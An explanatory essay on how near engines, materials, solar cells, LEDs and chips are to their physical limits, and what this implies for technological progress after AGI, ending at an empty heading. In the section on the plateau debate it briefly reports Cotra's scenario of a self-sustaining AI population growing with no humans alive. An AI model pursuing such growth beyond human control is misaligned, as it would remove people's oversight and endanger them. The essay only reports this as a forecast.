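# How close technology is to its physical limits, and what that means for the world after AGI

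## What is the claim, and what counts as a physical limit?

A physical limit is a bound that the laws of physics place on the performance of a machine, material or process, whatever its design. No signal travels faster than light, and no engine delivers more energy than it takes in. Engineers have measured their progress against such limits since the nineteenth century, when people studying steam engines wanted to know the most work they could get from a tonne of coal.

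The same question now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work humans do. Some researchers expect it to be followed by artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI more capable than large organisations of humans. If such systems took over science and engineering, their effect on the physical world would depend in part on how much better technology can become. Some writers think little improvement remains in many fields, while others expect centuries' worth of it within a few years.

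### A plateau or a leap

In *Beyond the Plateau*, an October 2025 essay on his website, Jason Willems expects progress to slow to a crawl. He argues that most technologies follow an S-shaped curve, with rapid gains early on and small ones later, and that many have already reached the flat part. His examples are data-centre cooling, solar panels, rocket-engine thrust and the density of transistors on a chip. He does not rule out runaway progress driven by AI, but he finds a plateau far more plausible and, on present knowledge, inevitable. He offers only guesses about where it begins. He thinks good augmented-reality glasses will very likely come before it, therapies for a broad set of autoimmune diseases probably will, and a space elevator on Earth probably won't. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, the writer Magnus Vinding explores the related idea of "end-state technologies",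 which nobody can improve further, and suggests that humanity may be close to at least some of them.

On the other side, Ajeya Cotra, who edits a newsletter on the future of AI, predicts that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technology radically faster than humans could. She thinks that a year or two into that process, the agents would likely have "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Molecular nanotechnology is manufacture by machines that place atoms or molecules at chosen positions. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, quotes her forecast.

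Cotra's own posts cover a wider range of possibilities than the quotation does. In "Takeoff speeds rule everything around me", an early 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the same two technologies are part of what she calls the "classic" fast view, which she does not adopt there. She supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft by 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months and then delivers centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. On the slower view, AI must also automate the physical production of chips and everything else it runs on before its progress becomes self-reinforcing, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics, as she describes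 them, expect research to speed up modestly at most. On a podcast with Robert Wiblin, she gave a "pretty good chance" to something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050. That is compatible with the quoted forecast, because its year or two begins only once the superhuman agents arrive.

Both writers accept that physical limits exist. In January 2026 Cotra described a population of AI systems that could keep growing with no humans alive until it neared hard physical limits. By then it might be running inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She thought a self-sustaining population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Willems cites the speed of light as a reason why travel between the stars will always be slow, but that limit still allows a spacecraft to travel at nearly the speed of light.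 The two disagree about how far present technology is from its limits and how fast anyone could approach them.

### The ceiling argument and the search argument

Epoch AI divides Cotra's forecast into two claims. The first, which Epoch considers quite plausible, is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research. The second is that enough of these systems could then build science-fiction technologies in a couple of years, which would mean that technology is held back mainly by a shortage of very able workers. Epoch objects that hardly anyone has examined the second claim by working out how hard a particular technology would be to develop.

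People make two objections to the claim, often in the same essay. The ceiling argument is that AI would find little because little better technology is physically possible. The search argument is that AI would find little soon because new technology takes a long time to find and test, however much is physically possible. Willems makes the ceiling argument with his flat S-curves, and the search argument when he says we cannot tell whether the next breakthrough will take years, decades or centuries.

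The speed of light limits how quickly a message can get from London to New York, and we already know how to approach that limit. The cities are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so light would take about 19 milliseconds to make the trip through empty space. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed and would take about 27 milliseconds along the same path. Sending the signal through air or a vacuum, in as straight a line as possible, would be faster and would not require a long research programme. But the signal would travel only about 1.5 times as fast as it does in fibre, and a superintelligence could not increase that gain.

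Rocketry had the opposite problem. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen could drive one fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity, while gunpowder could not. As Epoch AI recounts, the first rocket reached outer space 41 years later. Some of that delay was due to a lack of money and interest, so we can't infer from it how long the search itself had to take, but the case does show that somebody can know a technology is possible decades before it exists.

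The distinction matters because AI affects the two arguments differently. More and better researchers shorten at least the thinking part of a search, but they don't change a physical limit. Measuring progress in human-paced years, as Cotra does, also assumes that those years of improvement are possible. In a field where machines already run close to their limit, there may not be another century of progress to compress.

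The search argument depends heavily on how much of research cannot be sped up. The blog post *the future will be weirder than that* argues that 500 more years of ordinary progress would yield at least molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. It concludes that superhuman AI working a hundred times faster could develop them in about five years. That follows only if every part of the work speeds up a hundredfold. If a tenth of the 500 years is spent waiting for experiments to finish and factories to be built, those 50 years remain, the other 450 shrink to 4.5, and the total is about 55 years. If waiting takes up only a hundredth, the total is about 10 years. Nobody knows the right fraction for a technology that does not exist yet, and well-chosen experiments would reduce it. Cotra apparently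 thinks it is small. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she writes that once AI has surpassed humans at AI research, taking over the production of chips, power and robots would be mainly a matter of putting AI in enough places and building enough machinery for it to operate.

### Four kinds of bound in one engine

Writers on both sides use the word "limit" for things of very different firmness. A steam power plant contains all of them.

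The conservation of energy is a law of nature. If 100 joules of heat enter an engine, no more than 100 joules of work can come out, whatever the engine's fuel or design.

A tighter bound comes from thermodynamics, the physics of heat. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. The total entropy, which for a flow of heat equals the energy divided by the absolute temperature, cannot fall. Let the steam be at 600°C, or 873 kelvin, and the cooling water at 25°C, or 298 kelvin. The 100 joules bring in 100/873, or about 0.115 joules per kelvin. The waste heat must carry away at least as much entropy at 298 kelvin, which takes about 34 joules. At most 66 joules are left for work. In general,

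maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot),

with both temperatures in kelvin. This is the Carnot limit.

No plant reaches the Carnot limit. Heat flows only from a hotter body to a colder one, and the smaller the difference, the slower the flow. An engine at the Carnot limit would have no temperature difference between the fire and the steam, so it would run infinitely slowly. If the designers accept a gap of 50 degrees at each end, the steam works between 823 and 348 kelvin, and the formula gives 58%. Efficiency falls further because water takes up much of its heat while warming and boiling, well below the top temperature, and because of friction in turbines and pumps. Good modern steam plants end up at around 45%. The practical ceiling is the highest efficiency that real materials, costs and reliability allow. It lies somewhere between that figure and the Carnot limit, but it has no sharp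 value because it shifts with prices. When fuel becomes more expensive, for instance, it pays to build larger heat exchangers that work across smaller gaps.

The 600°C limit comes from the available materials, because steel under load slowly stretches when it gets hot enough. An engine that could take in its heat at 1,500°C would have a Carnot limit of 83%. The limit can rise without breaking any law of thermodynamics because it depends on the two temperatures the engine works between. Often an alloy that would withstand more heat does exist but costs too much or cracks too soon, so cost or reliability sets the bound.

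These four kinds of bound recur throughout technology, and they deserve different amounts of trust as predictions. Laws of nature are the firmest, but the limits they set may be far beyond current technology. Willems correctly gives Einstein's E = mc² as the upper limit on nuclear energy, but splitting uranium converts only about a thousandth of the fuel's mass into energy, so the limit is roughly a thousand times what reactors get from the fuel they split. The limit is therefore no evidence that a plateau is near, although the difficulty of converting the rest of the mass may be good evidence of one.

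Thermodynamic minimums also follow from physical laws, but their size depends on the task. For example, the Gibbs floor is the least energy that thermodynamics allows for making a material from its natural feedstock, so it depends on the feedstock. Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information, and it falls as the computer gets colder. Engineers can sometimes avoid such a limit by changing the process. A fuel cell turns chemical energy into electricity without first making heat, so the Carnot formula does not apply to it, though thermodynamics still limits it in another way.

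With materials, we may not know where the limit is. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but all those known to work at ordinary pressure need deep cooling. Willems points out that we have no way of knowing whether the highest operating temperature found so far is the highest that nature allows. That is fair, but it supports the plateau less than he suggests, because an unknown limit could be high.

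Limits set by cost and reliability are the easiest to overcome. Willems gives two examples of what he calls "economic gravity". The cost of each transistor, which used to fall, is now rising, and we could build a particle collider 100 kilometres round but almost certainly not one of 1,000 kilometres. He adds that as transistors shrink, electrons leak through their barriers, and correcting the resulting errors uses up the gain from shrinking them. The leakage is a physical effect, but the price of a collider depends on wages, builders' productivity and the wealth of whoever pays, all of which AGI would presumably change. His other examples, slow permits and environmental review for power grids and large plants, are not physical limits.

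### Headroom, orders of magnitude and doubling time

Headroom is the factor between present performance and the limit on one stated measure. For the steam plant it is 66 divided by 45, or about 1.5. For nuclear fuel, measured against E = mc², it is about 1,000, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

How close a technology is to its limits can depend on the measure, so calling it "near its limits" means little without naming one. A motor that turns 95% of its electricity into motion has headroom of only about 1.05 in efficiency. But engineers could in principle halve its waste heat repeatedly, and its price or weight might still fall a lot.

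How long the headroom lasts depends on the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. A headroom of H allows log₂ H doublings, so at a steady pace it lasts log₂ H times the doubling time. A headroom of 1,000 allows about ten doublings. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. That means it has doubled roughly every 20 months and grown by more than ten orders of magnitude in total. The report estimates that effective compute, which also counts larger investment and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year and so doubles in under four months. A headroom of 1,000 would last 17 years at the slower rate and three years at the faster one.

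This is why we can infer so little about when growth will end from a proof that it must. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, argues from known physics that technology and the economy must eventually reach a ceiling. If that ceiling were twenty orders of magnitude above today's level, reaching it would take about 66 doublings. That would be some 1,700 years if the economy doubled every 25 years, but 66 years if it doubled annually. Growth would probably slow well before the ceiling, as in an S-curve, so the last doublings would take longer than calculated here.

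### Superintelligence without omnipotence

Genewein and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They warn that even this system would not be omnipotent, and that progress far beyond AGI does not guarantee that ASI could cure ageing, rearrange matter at will with nanobots, upload human brains or build Dyson spheres, structures that would capture most of a star's light.

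Their reasons include limits on what technology can achieve and limits on how quickly it can get there. From fundamental physics, they list the speed of light, Landauer's limit, and bounds on how fast a computer can run and how much information a region of space can hold. They note that some experiments must run in real time. Where no simulation is precise enough, as may be the case with living organisms or whole economies, even a superintelligence has to wait for the results. Manipulating matter involves both kinds of limit, because some logically possible arrangements of atoms cannot exist in a finite space with finite energy, and building the others takes time, energy and materials. They also list incomplete knowledge, problems too complex to compute in practice, and the limits of logic.

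Genewein and colleagues say they are not certain, and they never say that nanobots or a cure for ageing are impossible. They also cannot rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating, and they concede that their limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about particular feats like these. Neither Willems nor Cotra can therefore cite the report as support. Whether a machine could assemble molecules or a person could live to 200 depends on narrower facts of chemistry and biology, since the speed of light rules out neither.

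## How close are today's machines and materials to their limits?

Many common machines and bulk materials are within a factor of two of their physical limits on energy efficiency, the measure engineers cite most often. On other measures, such as the strength of a material or the energy a battery holds per kilogram, the best products fall short of their limits by a factor of seven or more. The table compares ten technologies, using a record or the best available product for each.

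| Technology | Measure | Best today | Physical limit | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Share of electricity turned into motion | about 99% (largest industrial motors) | 100% | 1.01 |
| Gas turbines with a steam cycle | Share of the fuel's heat turned into electricity | about 64% | 84% (Carnot limit between 1,900 and 298 kelvin) | 1.3 |
| Silicon–perovskite solar cells | Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 35.5% (laboratory cell) | 43% | 1.2 |
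| LEDs | Lumens of white light per watt | about 210 (household bulbs) | 325 | 1.5 |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | about 500 (lithium cells in small production) | about 3,500 (lithium reacting with oxygen) | 7 |
| Steel | Megajoules per kilogram, from ore | about 13 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Aluminium | Megajoules per kilogram, from refined ore | about 57 | 29 | 2 |
| Ammonia | Megajoules per kilogram, from air, water and natural gas | about 28 | about 20 | 1.4 |
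| Optical fibre | Signal speed as a share of light's speed in a vacuum | over 99% (hollow fibre) | 100% | under 1.01 |
| Structural materials | Tensile strength in gigapascals | about 8 (carbon fibre) | about 130 (graphene) | 16 |

The figures for motors, turbines, batteries and carbon fibre come from manufacturers, who publish their best results, so typical products perform worse. Some of the limits are also firmer than others. The limit for motors follows from the conservation of energy. The battery limit includes only the lithium and oxygen that react, not the casing and electrodes a working battery needs, and chemists know of reactions that release still more energy per kilogram. The limit for structural materials comes from tests on tiny flakes of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Larger pieces are weaker because they contain flaws where cracks can start. In 2018 researchers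 at Tsinghua University measured strengths of more than 80 gigapascals in centimetre-long bundles of carbon nanotubes, ten times the strength of the best carbon fibre, but nobody makes cables that strong.

### Limits that move with the design

Hollow fibres, which carry light through air, also got around a limit that had seemed fixed. Even the purest glass scatters a little light, so glass fibres lose at least about 0.14 decibels per kilometre. At that rate, 4% of the light survives 100 kilometres. In 2025 researchers at the University of Southampton and Microsoft reported a hollow fibre that loses 0.091 decibels per kilometre, so 12% of the light survives the same distance.

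Something similar happened with solar cells. A cell with a single light-absorbing layer cannot use photons below a certain energy, and it wastes any energy above that threshold as heat. These losses cap its efficiency at 33.7%, which physicists call the Shockley–Queisser limit. A second layer with a different threshold captures some of the energy the first one wastes. According to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026), the limit is 43% for silicon paired with perovskite, a family of crystals that manufacturers can lay down as thin films. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi presented its record cell of this kind, with an efficiency of 35.5%, in July 2026. If both materials could be chosen freely, the limit would be about 46%, and with an unlimited number of layers it would be just under 70%.

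Expensive solar cells with three layers reached 39.5% efficiency in 2022, and LONGi has now passed 35% with two layers. *The Delusion of Infinite Economic Growth*, an opinion article in Scientific American, gives "about 35 percent" as a hard limit for solar cells, but that is roughly right only for cells with one layer.

Progress towards the 43% is slow. LONGi's record was 33.9% in November 2023, according to pv Europe's *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells* (2026), and has since risen by about 0.6 percentage points a year. At that pace the remaining 7.5 points would take over twelve years, and gains usually shrink as a technology nears its limit. Larger devices are also less efficient than the record cell. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026) lists 34.3% for a cell of 261 square centimetres and 31.4% for the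 better of two modules.

### The energy needed to make materials

In 2026, while estimating how fast a solar-powered economy could grow, the physicist Damon Binder compared the energy that industry uses per kilogram of 123 materials with the Gibbs floor, the thermodynamic minimum. He took the industrial figures from an engineering database by Michael Ashby and calculated the floors from standard tables of chemical energies.

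Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and separating the oxygen from the iron takes at least 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron, whatever the furnace design. Most of the minimums Binder calculated are between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

The database makes industry look further from these floors than it is, because it counts the fuel burned to generate electricity. If a power station turns 40% of its heat into electricity, a process that uses 10 megajoules of electricity is recorded as using 25. Counting the electricity itself instead removes much of the gap. Binder takes the world's best practice for iron and aluminium from a 2008 survey by Ernst Worrell and colleagues. He finds that it is within about a factor of two of the floor, and that these ratios have barely changed in decades. The aluminium figure in the table is consistent with this. It adds the 44 megajoules (12.3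 kilowatt-hours) of electricity that an efficient modern smelter uses per kilogram to about 13 megajoules for the carbon electrodes, which burn away.

Copper ore usually contains sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than it takes to free the metal. The Gibbs floor is therefore below zero, as it is for 10 other materials on Binder's list, so a headroom ratio is meaningless. Most of the energy used to produce copper goes into processing rock, about 200 tonnes for each tonne of metal. If grinding takes 15 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, that comes to 11 megajoules per kilogram of copper. By one estimate, crushing rock is about 1% efficient, so the physical headroom is large, but no existing machine can exploit much of it.

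Such gaps close slowly partly because running a process faster takes more energy per unit of output. A chemical process at its Gibbs floor would run infinitely slowly, as would an engine at the Carnot limit. An aluminium smelter passes current through molten salt at about 4 volts per cell, and roughly 1.5 of those volts go to overcoming the salt's resistance. Halving the current would reduce that to 0.75 volts, so the smelter would use almost a fifth less electricity per kilogram of aluminium. But it would need twice as many cells for the same output. The cells would also need much better insulation, because heat from the resistance keeps the salt molten at about 960°C and there would be less of it.

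Binder's general explanation is that moving closer to the minimum energy use usually requires extra stages of heat recovery and tighter control of conditions, which make the plant more expensive. A plant that already uses at most twice the minimum can save no more than half its energy, and each further step tends to save less and cost more. If AI and robots made plants much cheaper to build, more of these steps would be worth the money. Sometimes, though, producers lack a better method. Titanium producers still use an old, energy-hungry process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

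### Vinding's efficiency argument

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding uses such limits to argue that economic growth probably won't become orders of magnitude faster. He writes that electric pumps and motors are around 90% efficient and that the best solar panels exceed 40%. Many technologies therefore cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient, and many can improve only marginally. His solar figure fits laboratory cells under concentrated sunlight better than panels. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) gives the record for a module without concentration as 34.4%, for a module of only 0.08 square metres. The lower figure hardly affects his argument, because even a panel at 34.4% could not become ten times more efficient.

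In a later essay, Vinding quotes the physicist Tom Murphy, who estimated in Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) how much energy the United States could save through efficiency. Heat engines accounted for about two-thirds of the country's energy use, and Murphy thought doubling their efficiency was probably impractical. Large gains elsewhere would not help much. For instance, about 10% of the energy went directly into heat, in uses such as furnaces and water heaters. Ideal heat pumps might cut that tenfold, but this would save only 9% of the country's energy. Murphy concluded that overall efficiency could perhaps double, which would take about 70 years at the 1% annual improvement he estimated for recent decades. He allowed that others might prefer a factor of three or four, but even a fourfold gain would take only 140 years at that rate.

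One critic accused Vinding of cherry-picking his examples and offered others with far more room for improvement. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. A typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight falling on it into food, and feeding the crop to animals cuts that by another factor of ten. Plant physiologists estimate that ordinary photosynthesis could convert at most around 5% of sunlight, although that counts the whole plant and not just the edible part.

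Murphy's post also covers heat pumps, but puts them within a factor of two or three of their limit. The difference comes mostly from the temperatures. A perfect heat pump delivers T(hot) / (T(hot) − T(cold)) units of heat per unit of electricity. For a room at 293 kelvin, that is about 29 when the outdoor air is 10 degrees colder than the room, but only about 10 when it is 30 degrees colder. A real pump that delivers four units is therefore below the limit by a factor of about seven in mild weather and 2.5 in cold weather. Larger radiators could recover some of that by narrowing the temperature range of the fluid inside the pump, which has to be colder than the outdoor air and hotter than the radiators.

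Vinding replied that he had never meant his examples to be representative. He had listed important technologies that were close to their limits, and he agreed that much room for progress remained elsewhere. He added that some large steps, such as reaching light-speed communication, cannot happen twice.

Another critic objected that progress usually comes from new technologies, not from perfecting a fixed list of old ones. The critic argued that examples of technologies with little room to improve don't rule out important ones with a lot of room, and suggested that harvesting fusion energy might be one. Vinding answered that some measures apply to a whole field rather than to a particular device. He said the efficiency of solar cells has risen more than fortyfold since the late nineteenth century and can now at most roughly double. He regards this as modest evidence against explosive growth,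 to be weighed alongside other evidence, such as the slowing pace of innovation.

The narrow claim holds despite these objections, because no inventor will make a motor ten times as efficient as today's. It is much weaker evidence that growth will be slow, since an economy can also grow by building more machines. Vinding answers that efficiency gains have accounted for much of past growth, so expansion without them would be more expensive. That may be true, but it is a claim about costs, which the efficiency limits do not settle.

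Murphy considered that people might find ways to do the same tasks with less energy, but he argued that some tasks have a minimum. One of his examples is a hot shower, which requires heating a certain volume of water. Warming 50 litres by 30 degrees takes 6.3 megajoules. But most of that heat runs down the drain, and a heat exchanger can use it to warm the incoming water, so a shower can be supplied with less energy than that.

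### What an efficiency limit leaves open: the case of lighting

Electric lighting is closer to its limit than most technologies that people still think of as improving. Murphy gives 14 lumens per watt for incandescent bulbs and 60 to 80 for the LEDs of 2011. The best household bulbs now reach about 210. The US Department of Energy's *2018 Solid-State Lighting* (2019) gives a practical limit of 255 for the usual kind of white LED and a theoretical limit of 325 for another kind. The usual kind makes blue light and sends part of it through a coating that turns it yellow or red. This conversion loses energy because yellow and red photons carry less energy than blue ones. Mixing light from LEDs of several colours avoids the loss but requires efficient green and amber LEDs, which the US Department of Energy (2025) singled out as still having room for improvement.

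Even these limits depend on what counts as white light. Murphy called 251 lumens per watt a "hard limit", but he assumed the full visible spectrum of daylight. The eye also sees a mixture of a few narrow bands of colour as white, and such a mixture can yield more lumens per watt. In 2014 the manufacturer Cree reported 303 lumens per watt from a laboratory LED. Products have improved more slowly. *R&D Challenges*, a page on American lighting research from soon after 2010, put the maximum at about 250 and predicted that the industry would reach it by about 2020.

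For a household, the remaining gain is tiny. Take a bulb that gives 800 lumens for three hours a day, with electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Light source | Lumens per watt | Power | Electricity per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent bulb | 14 | 57 watts | 63 kWh | $12.50 |
| Best household LED | 210 | 3.8 watts | 4.2 kWh | $0.83 |
| LED at the theoretical limit | 325 | 2.5 watts | 2.7 kWh | $0.54 |

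Switching from incandescent bulbs to LEDs saves almost $12 a year, and perfecting the LED would save another 29 cents. Vinding's argument therefore works well for lamps' electricity use.

LEDs also became cheaper. The US Department of Energy's goals for 2008 included a price of $25 per thousand lumens, which meant $20 for the LEDs in an 800-lumen bulb. By January 2020, according to the department's *2019 Lighting R&D* (2020), price was no longer a barrier for consumers. The limit of 325 lumens per watt doesn't determine how cheaply a factory can make an LED.

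LEDs can also do things that a hot filament cannot. The department's report mentions new lamp shapes and more precise delivery of the right light at the right time. Its research programme includes lighting for crops and ultraviolet light that kills germs. An LED can switch on and off millions of times a second, fast enough to carry data, while a filament takes a noticeable fraction of a second to cool. None of these uses required LEDs to approach the efficiency limit.

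The limit on LEDs applies to producing light, but people mostly want light in order to see. If the light reaching someone's face measures 100 lux (100 lumens per square metre), two pupils 3 millimetres wide together receive about 0.0014 lumens. An 800-lumen bulb therefore produces more than 500,000 times as much light as enters one person's eyes. An ordinary lamp can't eliminate most of this excess, because people want to look around and several may share the room. Glasses that amplified faint light or projected an image directly into the eye could eliminate much more of it without exceeding the limit on LEDs.

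### Cheaper, lighter and different machines

Electric motors have even less room than LEDs to become more efficient, but some designs have become much lighter. An ordinary 75-kilowatt industrial motor weighs around half a tonne. In 2025 the British company YASA reported a peak of 750 kilowatts from a motor weighing 12.7 kilograms. The comparison overstates the improvement, because YASA's motor can sustain its peak only briefly, while the industrial one runs all day. Still, a motor that light makes possible vehicles that would be impractical with a heavier one, even if both are equally efficient.

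Sometimes a less efficient device is more useful. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Set World Record for Solar Cell Efficiency* (2026) announced a 28.04%-efficient cell made of perovskite and organic materials, well below LONGi's 35.5%. But the new cell is light and flexible, and its developers see uses for it in wearable devices and space stations.

The history of electricity also suggests that new uses can matter more than efficiency. The physicist Robert Ayres found that power generation became far more efficient during the twentieth century, but the average efficiency with which people used electricity barely rose, as efficient uses lost market share to inefficient ones. Electricity still transformed homes and factories over that century, and most of that change would not show up in measurements of how efficiently people used it.

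Efficiency matters more directly where energy makes up much of a product's cost, as in bulk metals. Suppose aluminium sells for $2.50 a kilogram and electricity costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 12.3 kilowatt-hours a good smelter uses per kilogram then cost 49 cents. If robots made labour and equipment almost free, the price could fall a long way, but not below 49 cents plus the cost of ore and electrodes. Smelting at the Gibbs floor would take about 8 kilowatt-hours and save another 17 cents. Halving the price of electricity instead would save about 25 cents.

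## How much further can computing go?

Computer chips have far more room to improve than motors or smelters. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule and that the physical limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is roughly three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The kind of chip that companies now make will probably stop improving well before that limit.

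### Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit follows from the same rule as the Carnot limit, that total entropy cannot fall. A memory cell that holds one unknown bit could be in either of two states, which gives it an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Erasing the bit means forcing the cell into one agreed state, whatever it held before. The cell's entropy drops to zero, so its surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T they gain it by absorbing heat:

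minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, which Forethought rounds to 3 × 10²⁰. To convert erasures into arithmetic operations, it assumes 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two numbers into one, which erases 8 bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10 erasures per operation, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

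The result depends heavily on the assumption of 10 erasures per operation, and ordinary circuits erase far more. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. An 8-bit multiplier needs roughly four times as many parts, most of which produce intermediate bits that the circuit later erases. If an operation erased 200 bits, the limit would drop to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ and the headroom to 150,000.

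In a room at 300 kelvin, cooling a computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy it needs. Landauer's limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin, but a refrigerator needs at least 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to the room, which cancels the saving. A computer in space could radiate its heat directly into the cold sky, but halving a radiator's temperature cuts the heat it gives off per square metre to a sixteenth.

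### Why real chips stop earlier

The table compares Landauer's limit with the energy several basic steps take. The two middle rows give theoretical or calculated values, and the last three give Ho and colleagues' rough figures for existing hardware.

| Step | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching a transistor reliably (theoretical minimum) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 to 350 |
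| Charging a 240-nanometre wire to 0.7 volts | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4,000 |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Transistors need a margin above Landauer's limit because heat jostles their electrons. In a simple model, the chance that this flips a bit behind an energy barrier E is e^(−E/kT). A barrier at the limit, kT ln 2, would make that chance one half, so the bit would be worthless. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances for an error every second. A barrier of 40 kT would still allow some 600 errors a second, while one of 60 kT, nearly 90 times the limit, would allow about one every nine days.

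Chips use more energy charging wires than switching transistors. To send a bit, a chip charges a wire and later discards the stored energy as heat. That energy is ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, which grows with the wire's length. Capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy by a factor of 49, and transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts. But at 0.036 volts, a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off, and Ho and colleagues expect the energy needed to correct the resulting errors to cancel the gain.

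Main memory is further away, so reading from it uses even more energy. Reading a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic. Designers therefore try to make chips use each number many times before fetching another.

All this energy ends up as heat. The H100 gives off 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres, roughly ten times as much per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. Engineers could shorten the wires by stacking circuits in layers, but each layer would add heat that has to leave through the same surface.

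Ho and colleagues combined the energy used by transistors and wires to estimate how efficient the present type of chip could become. Their central value is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. This is the source of Forethought's figure of 200 for present technology. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so anything from 40 to 1,000 is plausible. The estimate counts mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out most memory traffic, which biases it upward. It also excludes designs that might do better, such as chips that compute inside their memory or send signals as light.

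Chips have made some of this improvement since 2022. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists a Meta chip that was 1.5 times as efficient as the H100. If efficiency has risen by 40% a year since the H100 came out, it can still improve by a factor of about 50, which would take another 12 years at that pace. Going from 10¹³ to Forethought's figure for Landauer's limit would take about 45 years at the same pace.

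Making data centres 50 times as efficient would take more than better graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. The rest goes to things such as networks, cooling and other processors, which would have to improve as well.

Today the price of computing depends more on the price of chips than on their energy efficiency. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues estimate that its electricity costs $3,000 over five years. If factories run by AI made chips almost free, computing would become about eleven times cheaper. After that, its price could fall further only with better efficiency or cheaper electricity.

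### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasures. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate loses the information about which one it was. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 and changes nothing else, so running it a second time restores the original bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that any computation can be done reversibly. The computer stores its intermediate results, copies the answer, and runs backwards to clear the intermediate results without erasing any information.

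The circuits must also recover the energy in their wires, which they can do by raising the voltage gradually and then letting the charge flow back to the power supply. Taking twice as long roughly halves the energy lost as heat. As with the aluminium smelter that runs at half the current, the saving requires more equipment. Suppose an operator ran H100-like chips at a tenth of their speed and saved 90% of the energy. Matching the output of one chip at full speed would take nine extra chips, which would cost $270,000 and save about $2,700 of electricity. The method makes sense only if chips become much cheaper compared with power, or if the circuits can save energy with little loss of speed.

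Reversible hardware is at an early stage. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a test chip had recovered part of the energy from its circuits. The chip was far simpler than a full processor, and no company sells a reversible processor that competes with GPUs. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially, for instance to make signals on different paths arrive at the right moment. Even a reversible computer must erase some information when it corrects errors or makes room for new data. Forethought leaves open how far beyond Landauer's limit such machines might go.

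### The most that a kilogram could compute

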